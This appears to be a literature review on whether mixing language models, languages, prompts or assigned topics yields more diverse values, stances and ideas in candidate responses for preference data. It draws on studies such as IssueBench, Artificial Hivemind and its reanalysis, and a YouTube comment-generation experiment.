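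Each set behind these averages came from a single model, so the averages don't directly measure what a mixture of models would achieve, but they do limit it. If each of the four responses came from a model picked at random from the 21, average coverage of traditional values would be between 15% and about 48%. It would be 15% if, on each prompt, all the models were equally likely to give a traditional answer. It would reach 48% only if each model always gave a traditional answer on some prompts and never on others, and those prompts differed between models so that every prompt had the same share of models answering traditionally. For survival values, the range is 30% to 76%.

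Even the top of the range for traditional values is below the 60% that Zhang and colleagues reached by asking one model for diverse values. Where real models fall in the range depends on whether different models depart from their usual stance on the same prompts. Other audits give some idea of whether they do.

### Similar stances on political issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the 21-model audit, but it uses political issues instead of everyday requests. It tested ten models from six families: Llama, Qwen, OLMo, DeepSeek, Grok and GPT. It drew 212 issues and thousands of writing requests ("write a blog about...") from real conversations with chatbots, and gave each model 1,000 different requests per issue. Another model then classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

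Each model had a clear default on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on an issue fell at the same point on the scale. The defaults were also very similar across models. GPT-4o-mini wrote negatively about domestic violence and avoided taking sides on the ethics of abortion, but wrote positively about gender-inclusive language, which is contested in the United States.

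Röttger and colleagues had polling data on 20 issues from a website popular with American voters. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. The models also sometimes agreed with each other more than Democrats did. For example, Democrats on the website were split almost evenly on the ethics of the death penalty, while all the models leaned clearly against it. The website's users chose to take part, so they may not represent voters in general, but this doesn't affect the finding that the models agreed with each other.

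Röttger and colleagues compared models using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Even the least similar pair of models had an average divergence below 0.03 across all issues, which the researchers call an extremely high degree of similarity.

That fairly describes the models' overall leanings, but the measure is not very sensitive to differences in rare stances. If one model criticizes a policy in 4% of its texts and another does so in 15%, and both are otherwise favourable, they diverge by only about 0.027. Yet a set of four responses would include at least one critical response 15% of the time with the first model and 48% of the time with the second. A developer looking for critical responses would have good reason to prefer the second model. Most pairs of models diverged by less than 0.027, however, and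 models from the same family diverged by less than 0.01.

The measure also pools 1,000 requests per issue. Two models that are each critical in 10% of their texts would look identical even if one was critical in its poems and the other in its essays. *IssueBench* shows that the models tend to have the same stance on the same issues, which makes the top of the 15–48% range unlikely, but it doesn't show whether they agree on individual prompts.

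The models were uniform by default but could write differently when prompted. When the request described an issue as a good thing, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 79% of issues, and when the request described it as a bad thing, it wrote consistently critical ones on 93%. Steering was harder where a model's default was strong.

### Models from different regions

The two clearest exceptions to the pattern in *IssueBench* concerned Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese models, were often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly negative. Qwen and DeepSeek also wrote favourably about China's political system more often than the others did, and almost never wrote negatively about it.

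Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) also found regional differences, on a larger scale, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a name. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person. The researchers tagged the figures with 61 political positions, such as support for the European Union, and compared the average ratings.

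The models differed according to where their makers were based. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were relatively favourable to figures associated with nationalization and with Russia or the Soviet Union. Models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the rest. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home.

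Much of the apparent conflict with the monoculture finding arises because the two kinds of study measure different things. For their regional comparisons, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average rating of each political position, which removes whatever the models have in common. A model can rate human rights activists less favourably than other models do and still rate them favourably. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from how models rate texts rather than what they write. The results also depend on which models were included. The pool contained Jais and Silma, built for Arabic, and Teuken, which its makers designed to reflect European values. A pool of popular American chatbots would have less of this variety, however many it contained.

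Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models often took opposing stances on several political issues. Some of those stances changed with the wording of the prompt and others did not. One would expect a model's origin to show most in disputes between countries. A Chinese and an American model have much less reason to differ on the "I'm struggling with a loss" prompt, and in Zhang and colleagues' audit the Chinese model Qwen leaned the same way as the other models in English.

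A few models from different regions are therefore likely to add more to a developer's candidate sets than many models from one region, at least on geopolitical topics. There is little sign that either approach helps much with everyday prompts.

### Changing the language instead of the model

Zhang and colleagues found one condition, Hindi, in which some models left their usual quadrant and shifted towards traditional and survival values. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models still leaned secular-rational and self-expressive, though with more scatter.

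Their example is a request for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement, accessibility and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. The Hindi answer is also plainer and more repetitive, so the difference might partly reflect weaker writing in Hindi. The judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English, so a simple scoring error is less likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers might get varied values by generating responses in one language and translating them into another, but they did not try it.

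A much larger study supports the idea that language matters more than the choice of model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages and on 14 topics. The models came from nine developers, and some were newer than any in Zhang and colleagues' audit. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers converted the passages to vectors and located the neutral ones on a line between the model's own arguments for and against. They then worked out what moved the neutral passages along that line.

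Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and all model-related factors accounted for 12%. The models largely shared the same pattern, since the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a correlation of 0.61. No language was consistently more conservative than another, and two languages that diverged on one topic could converge or swap sides on another.

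But only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% came from differences between the ten prompts for the same topic, which varied in wording, genre and the aspect of the topic they asked about. The 88% share was the same at a temperature of 0, so it was not due to random word choice. By this measure, rewriting the prompt moves a model's neutral point far more than switching to another model does.

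The method probably understates how much models differ, though. Each neutral point is relative to the arguments that the same model wrote, so two models with quite different ideas of a moderate position could get the same score. All 11 models also received the same translated phrases, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from the translations. For individual passages, the scores agreed only modestly with human raters, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between raters. The conclusions are based on averages over whole topics, where agreement was better.

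Researchers also disagree about how general the language effect is. Alali and colleagues found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. But *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work that found very few significant differences between languages and concluded that models' political opinions largely carry over from one language to another.

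Even if prompting in Hindi does produce different stances, they may not be the stances of Hindi speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether their language pattern matched known differences in cultural values, and found no match beyond chance. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of how varied models' factual claims are, found that what models say about particular countries reflects English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge. The study also found that the variety of claims has generally increased over time, which is encouraging for newer models. But a model can draw on a wider range of facts about a country and still be no more likely to offer a prayer to someone mourning there.

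## Comparisons of how similar different models' texts are

Measuring the similarity of whole texts takes less work than classifying their stances, and it works on any prompt. The best-known finding is that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. What this implies about values depends on which features of a text affect the similarity score and on the baseline used for comparison.

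### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure the closeness of two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom adjusts for the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

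Two texts on the same topic can get a high similarity score even when their stances are opposite. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for topic and one for stance, and a religious condolence gets (10, 1) while a secular one gets (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Real embeddings don't separate topic and stance this neatly, but two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, all of which raise the score.

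Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model used to compute them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) found that the same human answers had an average similarity of 0.66 when measured with one embedding model and 0.73 with another. A score of 0.8 therefore means little without a baseline from the same embedding model.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots, all of which people had confirmed were open-ended. They tested more than 70 models and reported mainly on 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers converted the answers into vectors with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model.

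For each model and request, the team averaged the similarity of all pairs among the 50 responses. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though both were Qwen models.

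In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses to each request, found the 50 most alike, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, they would all have come from one.

The paper's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time." In a two-dimensional plot of the responses, most clustered around time as a river, and a smaller group around time as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce true diversity, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to get a diverse candidate set that way.

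### The choice of baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models. Their main objection is that the original baseline was far too low. It compared responses to unrelated prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. When Schaeffer's team repeated the measurement, the median similarity of such pairs was about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that, whoever wrote them.

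A fairer baseline is the similarity of two responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the responses to 50 prompts with a clustering algorithm. For 15 prompts, they also had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, assign each response to one core idea. With clustering, the different-idea pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. With Claude's labels, the median was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. Jiang's team reported similarities between models of 0.71 to 0.82, so the low end of their range is about the median for responses that express different ideas.

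Some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues note that same-prompt pairs in the original paper exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as their own different-idea pairs. That ratio probably overstates the remaining effect across many models, because it uses the 61.2% rate for responses from the same model. Their abstract gives a rate of 28–44% for all same-prompt pairs, only about 1.4 times the rate for different-idea pairs.

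Schaeffer's team also tested how well the cosine predicts whether two responses share an idea. When they compared a pair that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the pair that shared an idea had the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The cosine therefore carries some information about ideas, but too little to classify individual pairs reliably.

The count of eight models is similarly hard to interpret, because nobody has measured what it would be for 25 writers who think differently. If the models were impossible to tell apart, 50 random responses would come from about 22 of the 25, and eight is closer to one than to 22.

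### Rivers, thieves and weavers

Listing what each response likens time to is a way to compare the time metaphors without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 do this for 2,150 of the original responses and for 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A response could contain more than one metaphor.

| Metaphor for time | Original responses (43 models) | New responses (15 models) |
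|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

The responses have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, including glaciers, candles and currency, rather than the two clusters originally described. This correction makes the models look more uniform on this prompt.

Much of the tail of rarer metaphors also comes from responses that list several. In the new set, 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in such lists. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% chose the river in the new set and 92% did in the original set. If a developer drew four single-metaphor responses at random from the original set, all four would compare time to a river about 72% of the time, even though the pool contains 43 models. Lists wouldn't help much, because an annotator who likes one metaphor in a list has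 to vote for the whole response.

Time is an extreme case, though. Schaeffer's team also gave the new models eleven other topics and labelled a sample of responses on each topic by main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the sample for time but 23% for nature. People may also favour the river, which has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

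The twelve topics also provide a check on the embedding scores. The pooled metaphors for hope had a lower average dissimilarity (0.32) than those for travel (0.35), but their ideas were more varied. The most common idea accounted for 24% of the responses about hope and 42% of those about travel. Across all twelve topics, the rankings by embedding dissimilarity and by variety of ideas agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.68. A developer who used embeddings to pick the topics with the most varied ideas would do better than chance but would make some clear mistakes.

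### Revisions to the original paper

The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. They quote a statement that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters", but the caption now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which describes the plot rather than the ideas. The revision is incomplete, since the main text still refers to "two primary visual clusters" and the limitations section still mentions a "dichotomy" between the river and weaver metaphors.

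The current text also describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale of the scores, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", which concedes the central point about the baseline.

Jiang and colleagues also changed their conclusion about remedies. They had tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that most responses were still very similar. Schaeffer's team quotes them as concluding that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The team objected that one sampling method's failure is not evidence about other methods, and reported that just rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity. The current text calls sampling and similar methods "an important part of the solution" and training "another crucial component".

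The similarity scores did not change. The dispute is about how to interpret them, and much of it depends on how similar answers written by people would be.

### Human answers to the same prompts

Davey and colleagues compared models with people, which neither of those papers did, though they used different prompts. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had about three human answers. They had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times and used the same embedding model as Jiang's team.

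| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Using different models instead of sampling one repeatedly increases the measured variety of texts, closing slightly more than half of the gap to the variety among a few people. Tripto and colleagues' theory of mixed models assumes this pattern.

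The result for single models is solid. The gap between one model and several people appeared in all 13 languages with three embedding models, and also with a measure that counts only shared four-character sequences. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could have explained the gap. But it barely changed when the team cut every answer to 500 characters.

The comparison between different models and different people matters for mixing models, but the evidence for it is weaker. Davey and colleagues report it for only one embedding model and do not describe checking whether text length affected it. In Basque the gap reversed, with people's answers more alike than the models'. The smallest models sometimes produced incoherent text outside English, which may partly explain the reversal, since incoherent text is unlike other text and so scores as highly diverse.

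The lower similarity among the three volunteers' answers shows that people's answers vary more overall than models' do. But the volunteers differ in effort, education and writing habits as well as in opinion, and some of the resulting variety would be as useless to a preference dataset about values as a model's frequent use of bullet points.

### Masking superficial differences

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measures variety before and after removing superficial differences. It compares six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with human writers on two kinds of teaching material, maths problems and comments on students' essays.

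Details that can vary without changing the task were masked before the texts' similarity was measured. These included the numbers in the maths problems and, in the essay comments, ready-made text that the student could paste in. For example, two comments that each tell a student to swap one phrase for another look different at first, but become nearly identical once the phrases are masked.

In the essay comments, masking raised the average similarity of the human writing only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.257. The models' scores rose much more, with Qwen-3.6-27B's going from 0.317 to 0.405. The six models' comments were 27–50% more similar than the human ones before masking and 48–59% more similar afterwards. Much of the models' apparent variety was in the suggested wording, so the unmasked scores understated the gap between the models and people.

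Masking had the opposite effect on the maths problems. The human-written problems used a wider range of contexts and objects than the models' problems, and masking removed this superficial variety. The models' excess similarity fell from 41–112% to 17–60%. Superficial variety can therefore distort a comparison in either direction. There is no general correction for it, so researchers have to decide what counts as superficial for each task.

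Tan and colleagues also classified the materials by what students had to do. About 49% of the human-written maths problems required a computation, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Corrections made up 25% of human comments on essays and 56% of the models'. Problems that required analysing someone's reasoning and problems that required connecting different representations each made up less than 1% of the models' output.

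When the team prompted the models for more variety, their vocabulary grew faster than the range of problems they wrote. The share of computation problems fell from 81% to 64%, but the rare types stayed about as rare as before. Models can also match the human similarity score while writing less varied comments than people do. The clearest example comes from a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, that the team fine-tuned on human comments. The average similarity of its comments fell to 0.249, almost exactly the human level. Yet the fine-tuned models in the study repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did, and fell back on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

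These results show that texts can become less alike in wording while the choices behind them stay much the same, which is the failure to worry about in a candidate set. They don't directly measure values, because a type of maths problem is not a stance.

### Separate scores for style and content

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, scored style and content separately and also assessed the values expressed. They created about 1,200 simulated people from World Values Survey records, assigned each one a position on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and had them discuss social issues in pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B played the parts in separate runs.

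For style, the team labelled each utterance by its function in the conversation, such as asking a question, and compared how often each speaker used each function. For content, they compared embeddings. They applied the same measures to OUMdials, a collection of human conversations.

Atif and colleagues compared speakers with one another and found that GPT-4o's simulated people were more alike in style than real people, with an average similarity of 0.86. In content, the simulated people were less alike, averaging below 0.6 for every model, compared with 0.73 for real people. These results could be read as showing that models repeat their style but vary their content.

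That conclusion depends on how one groups the conversations. The simulated farmers discussed water limits and crop prices, while the simulated students discussed tuition fees, so comparing speakers across groups partly measures the difference between topics. When the team compared conversations on the same topic, the humans were the least varied group. Content similarity was above 0.75 for both the humans and GPT-4o, and 0.63 for Gemma. When the team compared one person's conversations on the same topic, the humans were the most varied group, with a content similarity of about 0.58.

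Gemma had the most varied style and content of the three models but was the worst at expressing the values it was given, so the variety in its conversations did not show that they represented the intended range of values. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed whether each simulated person clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. About 44% did so with GPT-4o, 45% with Gemini and 32% with Gemma. By the end of the simulation, 39% of Gemma's simulated people held a combination of traditional and survival values, although only 10% had been assigned it.

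These percentages are rough, because the judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators on a sample of 40 conversations. The lean towards traditional and survival values is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found with everyday prompts. This may be because the simulated people had assigned backgrounds and many discussed wages, prices or benefits, which tend to bring up economic security. If so, a model's lean on these axes depends a good deal on the topic and the role it is playing.

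### From similarity to stance

Embedding scores carry some information about stance. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) analysed online deliberation platforms, where people write statements and vote on each other's, and found that participants were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were close to those of their own. The paper cautions that close statements may also share a topic, wording or style that happens to correlate with people's preferences. The responses in a candidate set all address the same prompt, so any part of the signal that came from topic is lost.

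Opposite stances on one topic are especially hard to separate. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge in searching for arguments on a given side, because arguments for and against a claim share so many of its words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example, a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the contradictory pair scored higher than the pair that agreed. This is a single example with one embedding model, but it shows that a near-perfect score doesn't guarantee agreement.

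Averaging similarity over a candidate set loses more information, since replacing one of four secular condolences with a religious one may barely change the average. High similarity between models is therefore only a reason to suspect that a stance is missing. Mixing models made responses less alike in Davey and colleagues' data, but either differences in format or a new point of view could have caused this. The dominance of the river metaphor is stronger evidence of uniformity because it comes from counting ideas, though it concerns imagery rather than values.

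Schaeffer and colleagues recommend calibrating similarity scores against human judgments before drawing conclusions from them. For preference data, this would mean scoring pairs of responses to the same prompt that people have marked as sharing a stance or not. If the two groups' scores largely overlap, a developer has to label the stances directly and count how many candidate sets contain each one.

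## Experiments that add models or assign topics

Mixing models makes a set of texts less alike, but so does asking one model to write about several topics. Tripto and colleagues varied models and topics separately in an experiment on YouTube comments. Assigning topics did more to vary the content, while using many models did more to vary the tone. The main measures did not include stance, so the relevance to preference data depends on how closely topic and tone correspond to people's viewpoints.

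### Four ways to write a comment thread

The team collected top-level comments on 7,574 English-language videos about news, pop culture and technology. The videos date from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written many of the comments. The abstract mentions over 2 million comments, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 1,114,214. The larger figure probably includes comments the team later filtered out, such as spam and very toxic ones.

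Language models then wrote comments on the same videos, working from the title, channel, date and a summary. The pool contained 35 models from nine providers. In the simplest setting, one model picked at random wrote all the comments on a video. In the second, about 15 models shared the work. The other two settings also assigned "aspects", meaning themes or styles of comment. In the third, one model wrote on every aspect in turn, and in the fourth, each of about 15 models wrote on just one. The team matched the lengths of the generated comments to the human ones in every setting.

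Even in the simplest setting, the prompt asked for a numbered list of "diverse and realistic" comments that sounded as if different users had written them, so the model could see its earlier comments when writing each new one. Adding models might help more when compared with a weaker baseline, in which each comment is sampled independently.

### Aspects taken from human comments

The team found aspects by clustering the human comments on each video. They used embeddings to group longer comments by meaning, and labels such as sentiment, humour and sarcasm to group one-sentence comments by tone. GPT-5 then summarised each cluster in a few sentences. The average video had eight or nine aspects.

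Of the comments on the trailer for *Blinded by the Light*, a film about a Bruce Springsteen fan, 65% were enthusiastic fan reactions, 13% were about emotional storytelling, and 2% were about South Asian and working-class identity. The models wrote comments on each aspect roughly in proportion to its share.

An aspect is usually broader than a stance. For example, "South Asian and working-class identity" gives a model a topic without specifying an opinion on it. But the summaries also described viewpoints, and the aspect prompts, unlike the plain prompts, included an explicit request for "different stances". Some of the apparent effect of aspects may come from that request.

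### Dispersion, coverage and alignment

Tripto and colleagues compared the threads on meaning, wording and tone. They used automatic classifiers to label each comment's tone, including sentiment, emotion, humour, sarcasm and formality. They then calculated three kinds of measure.

Dispersion is how much the comments in a thread differ from one another. For meaning, it is the average embedding dissimilarity between pairs of comments. For tone, it is based on the Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen comments have different labels:

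1 − (sum of the squared shares of each label).

If 80% of comments are informal and 20% are formal, the index is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32.

Coverage is how much of the human discussion the generated comments reach. For meaning and tone, the team clustered the human comments and counted a cluster as covered if at least one generated comment fell into it. They weighted each cluster by its share of the human comments, so a thread that missed only a cluster with 10% of them would score 0.9. High coverage is much easier to achieve in a thread than in a candidate set, because a thread has many more chances to reach each cluster.

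Alignment is how closely the proportions match. A generated thread with one sad comment and 99 joyful ones covers sadness, but it aligns poorly with a human thread that is half sad.

### What aspects and models each added

| Comments written by | Dispersion of meaning | Dispersion of tone | Coverage of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Many models | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
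| One model, with aspects | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Many models, with aspects | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| People | 0.65 | 0.86 | (reference) |

One model scored 0.09 lower than people on meaning. Using many models closed a third of that gap, and assigning aspects to a single model closed more than half. Adding other models to the assigned aspects gained only another 0.01. The two methods differed more on coverage of meaning, which rose from 0.73 to 0.78 with many models and to 0.92 with aspects. Combining them made no significant further difference.

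Tone showed the opposite pattern. Using many models raised coverage of the human range from 0.83 to 0.88 and brought the proportions closer to the human ones. Giving aspects to a single model did neither, even though many of the aspects described tone, such as how people had joked or complained.

Human comments were the most varied in meaning and, on nearly every measure, in wording. According to the main text, they were also the most varied in tone, but in the detailed results, comments from many models scored slightly higher, at 0.87 against 0.86. More variety than people show isn't necessarily an improvement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends pairing coverage with "validity", the share of a model's views that people support or find defensible, because a system can look more pluralistic just by producing more views.

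The dispersion scores for tone are also hard to interpret. The appendix defines them as an average of the Simpson index over eight features, five of which have only two labels. A two-label feature can't score above 0.5, so the average couldn't exceed about 0.62. Every reported score is at least 0.80, so the team must have calculated them in some other way. Most of the rise from 0.83 to 0.87 came from the technology videos. In news and pop culture, using many models raised the score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

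### Varied tone, similar stance

Tone, like wording, can vary while the stance stays the same. A joke, an angry outburst, a formal objection and a sarcastic compliment to the finance minister could all oppose the same new tax.

Tone can partly indicate stance, since supporters and opponents of a tax probably differ in how angry they sound. But the experiment's most direct evidence on viewpoints gives little support for using many models alone. Two people rated sets of ten comments on 30 videos for the diversity of their "viewpoints and expressions", on a scale from 1 to 5. One model's comments averaged 3.47 and many models' comments averaged 3.58, but the difference was not significant. Comments from many models with aspects averaged 3.98, and people's comments averaged 4.12. Judge models rated the same sets for variety of "viewpoints or stances" and produced the same ranking, again with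 no significant difference between one model and many.

With 30 videos and only fair agreement between the two raters, the evaluation could have missed a modest benefit. The raters also didn't score the setting in which one model wrote with aspects, so their ratings can't show whether the higher score depended on using many models.

In another part of the study, three judge models classified comments on 21 videos from Fox News, MSNBC and CNBC as liberal, conservative or neutral. The team used these labels to test whether generated comments could serve as examples for a stance classifier. They did not use them to compare how often each setting produced liberal and conservative comments, which would have been much more useful for preference data.

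Data that covers a range of topics can still leave out viewpoints. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. It measured how well the generated reviews covered aspects, which are the things reviewers discuss, and perspectives, which are the ways reviewers combine them. Every model covered perspectives considerably less well than aspects. Part of that gap is expected, because a combination is harder to match than its parts.

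Single models also do poorly when researchers count viewpoints directly. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a study of 1,208 Americans to measure how well eight models represented people's viewpoints on 60 questions. On average, the models scored 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, about half the 0.73 coverage of meaning that one model reached in the YouTube experiment. However, a whole comment thread gives a model far more room to include different viewpoints.

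The YouTube results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that 21 models leaned towards the same values, because models can differ in how often they joke, complain or write formally and still give much the same advice.

### Aspects inferred without human comments

The comparison between aspects and models was not entirely fair, because models given aspects had in effect received a summary of the test's answers. The aspects came from clusters of human comments, and the coverage test checked whether the generated comments reached clusters of those same comments.

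Tripto and colleagues addressed this with about 100 newer videos in each subject area, published between November 2025 and early January 2026. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the models writing comments, proposed aspects from each video's description and the typical length of its comments, without seeing the comments themselves. They compared three settings on these videos and left out the plain single model.

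| Subject | Many models | One model, with aspects | Many models, with aspects | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pop culture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Technology | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

These scores measure dispersion of meaning, and they closely match the original results. A single model with inferred aspects produced more varied comments than many models without them, so its advantage did not depend on access to the human discussion. Its advantage in coverage of meaning shrank, however. In news, one model with aspects scored 0.90 and many models scored 0.77, but in technology one model with aspects scored 0.92 and many models scored 0.91.

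The summary of this check omits tone, so it doesn't show whether many models kept their advantage in tone. The check also doesn't separate the effect of assigning a topic from that of asking for different views, because the aspect prompts still asked for "different stances" and the prompt for GPT-5.2 asked for "diverse perspectives". That may not matter much to a developer, since both instructions are easy to add.

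### Varying the sampling settings

Tripto and colleagues also tested whether varying how a single model sampled words would make its output more diverse. Dispersion of meaning rose only from 0.56 to 0.57, and a measure of repeated phrases worsened from 0.55 to 0.90, compared with 0.07 for people. They conclude that random sampling alone is not enough to recover human diversity.

Their test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The ordinary single-model setting already used a temperature of about 1. The varied setting picked from 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, so it mostly lowered the temperature and never raised it. Lower temperatures make output less random, so the greater repetition is to be expected.

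Temperature can have a large effect on how many human answers models cover. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested five open models at temperatures of 0.3 and 1 on tasks such as listing uses for a rope. They counted a human answer as covered if a model's answer was close enough to it in embedding space. Average coverage of the rope answers rose from 21% at 0.3 to 50% at 1. The share of the models' answers that fell within the range of human answers dropped from 97% to 92%, so some of the extra variety came from answers unlike anything people had written.

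### Diminishing returns from added models

When Tripto and colleagues increased the number of models per video, diversity rose sharply at first and then levelled off, much as the formula for mixtures predicts. They also found that models from the same provider wrote more similar texts than models from different providers. This held for comments on 30 videos, for paragraphs on general topics, and for the similarity scores from *Artificial Hivemind*, which they regrouped by provider. Four models from four companies are therefore likely to give more varied text than four versions of one company's model. The similarity within providers could reflect a shared writing style as much as shared values, although Röttger and colleagues found that models from the same family were especially close in their political stances.

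The number of comments mattered too. In several of the settings with generated comments, small sets were at least as diverse as human ones, but they lost diversity faster than human sets as they grew. A model can write a few comments that look as varied as people's and then start repeating itself. The dissimilarity of four responses is therefore not enough on its own to show whether a model has as wide a range of things to say as people do.

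### The average model and the best model

The YouTube experiment compared many models with one model picked at random, which is effectively a comparison with the average model. A developer could instead find the most varied model and use only that. Yang and colleagues compared this option with an equal mixture of ten configurations (five models at two temperatures each), keeping the total number of responses fixed. The table shows the percentage of human responses covered.

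| Task | Average configuration | Best configuration | Mixture of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35% | 62% | 56% |
| Ten unrelated words | 39% | 67% | 68% |
| Harry Potter stories | 47% | 55% | 54% |

An equally large sample of other people covered about 89% on each task. The mixture always beat the average configuration, but it beat the best one only on the word task, by just one percentage point. Half of the mixture's responses came from the low-temperature configurations, so a mixture of the five models at a temperature of 1 might have done better.

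The best configuration also varied by task. Ministral-8B covered the most rope answers, while Qwen2.5-7B did best on the other two tasks but covered only 37% of the rope answers. Yang and colleagues found the best ones by comparing them all with human responses, which a developer often can't do in advance. Mixing models is a reasonable safeguard against picking a poor one, even if the mix rarely outperforms the best single model.

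Keeping every response from all ten configurations, ten times as many as in the human sample, raised coverage to roughly 70–80%, still below the human figure. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses. With the rope, the best configuration covered 70% as many human answers as other people did overall, but only 41% as many among the most unusual 30%. "Unusual" means far from other responses in embedding space, so these answers aren't necessarily minority viewpoints. Still, high average coverage doesn't guarantee that rare viewpoints are covered, because it can come mostly from common answers.

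### Systems that pool models for pluralism

Some researchers combine models to serve different cultures. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate social etiquette. The models read about 2,600 short stories, each set in one of 75 countries, and judged whether a character's behaviour followed local norms, broke them or did neither. The two models each gave an answer, commented on the other's, and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided.

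Debate produced more accurate answers than the models gave separately for 20 of the 21 pairs, and it also made accuracy more even across cultural groups. But the larger model that settled disagreements scored 79.2% on its own, and only two pairs matched that. A developer with access to the larger model would usually have done at least as well by asking it directly.

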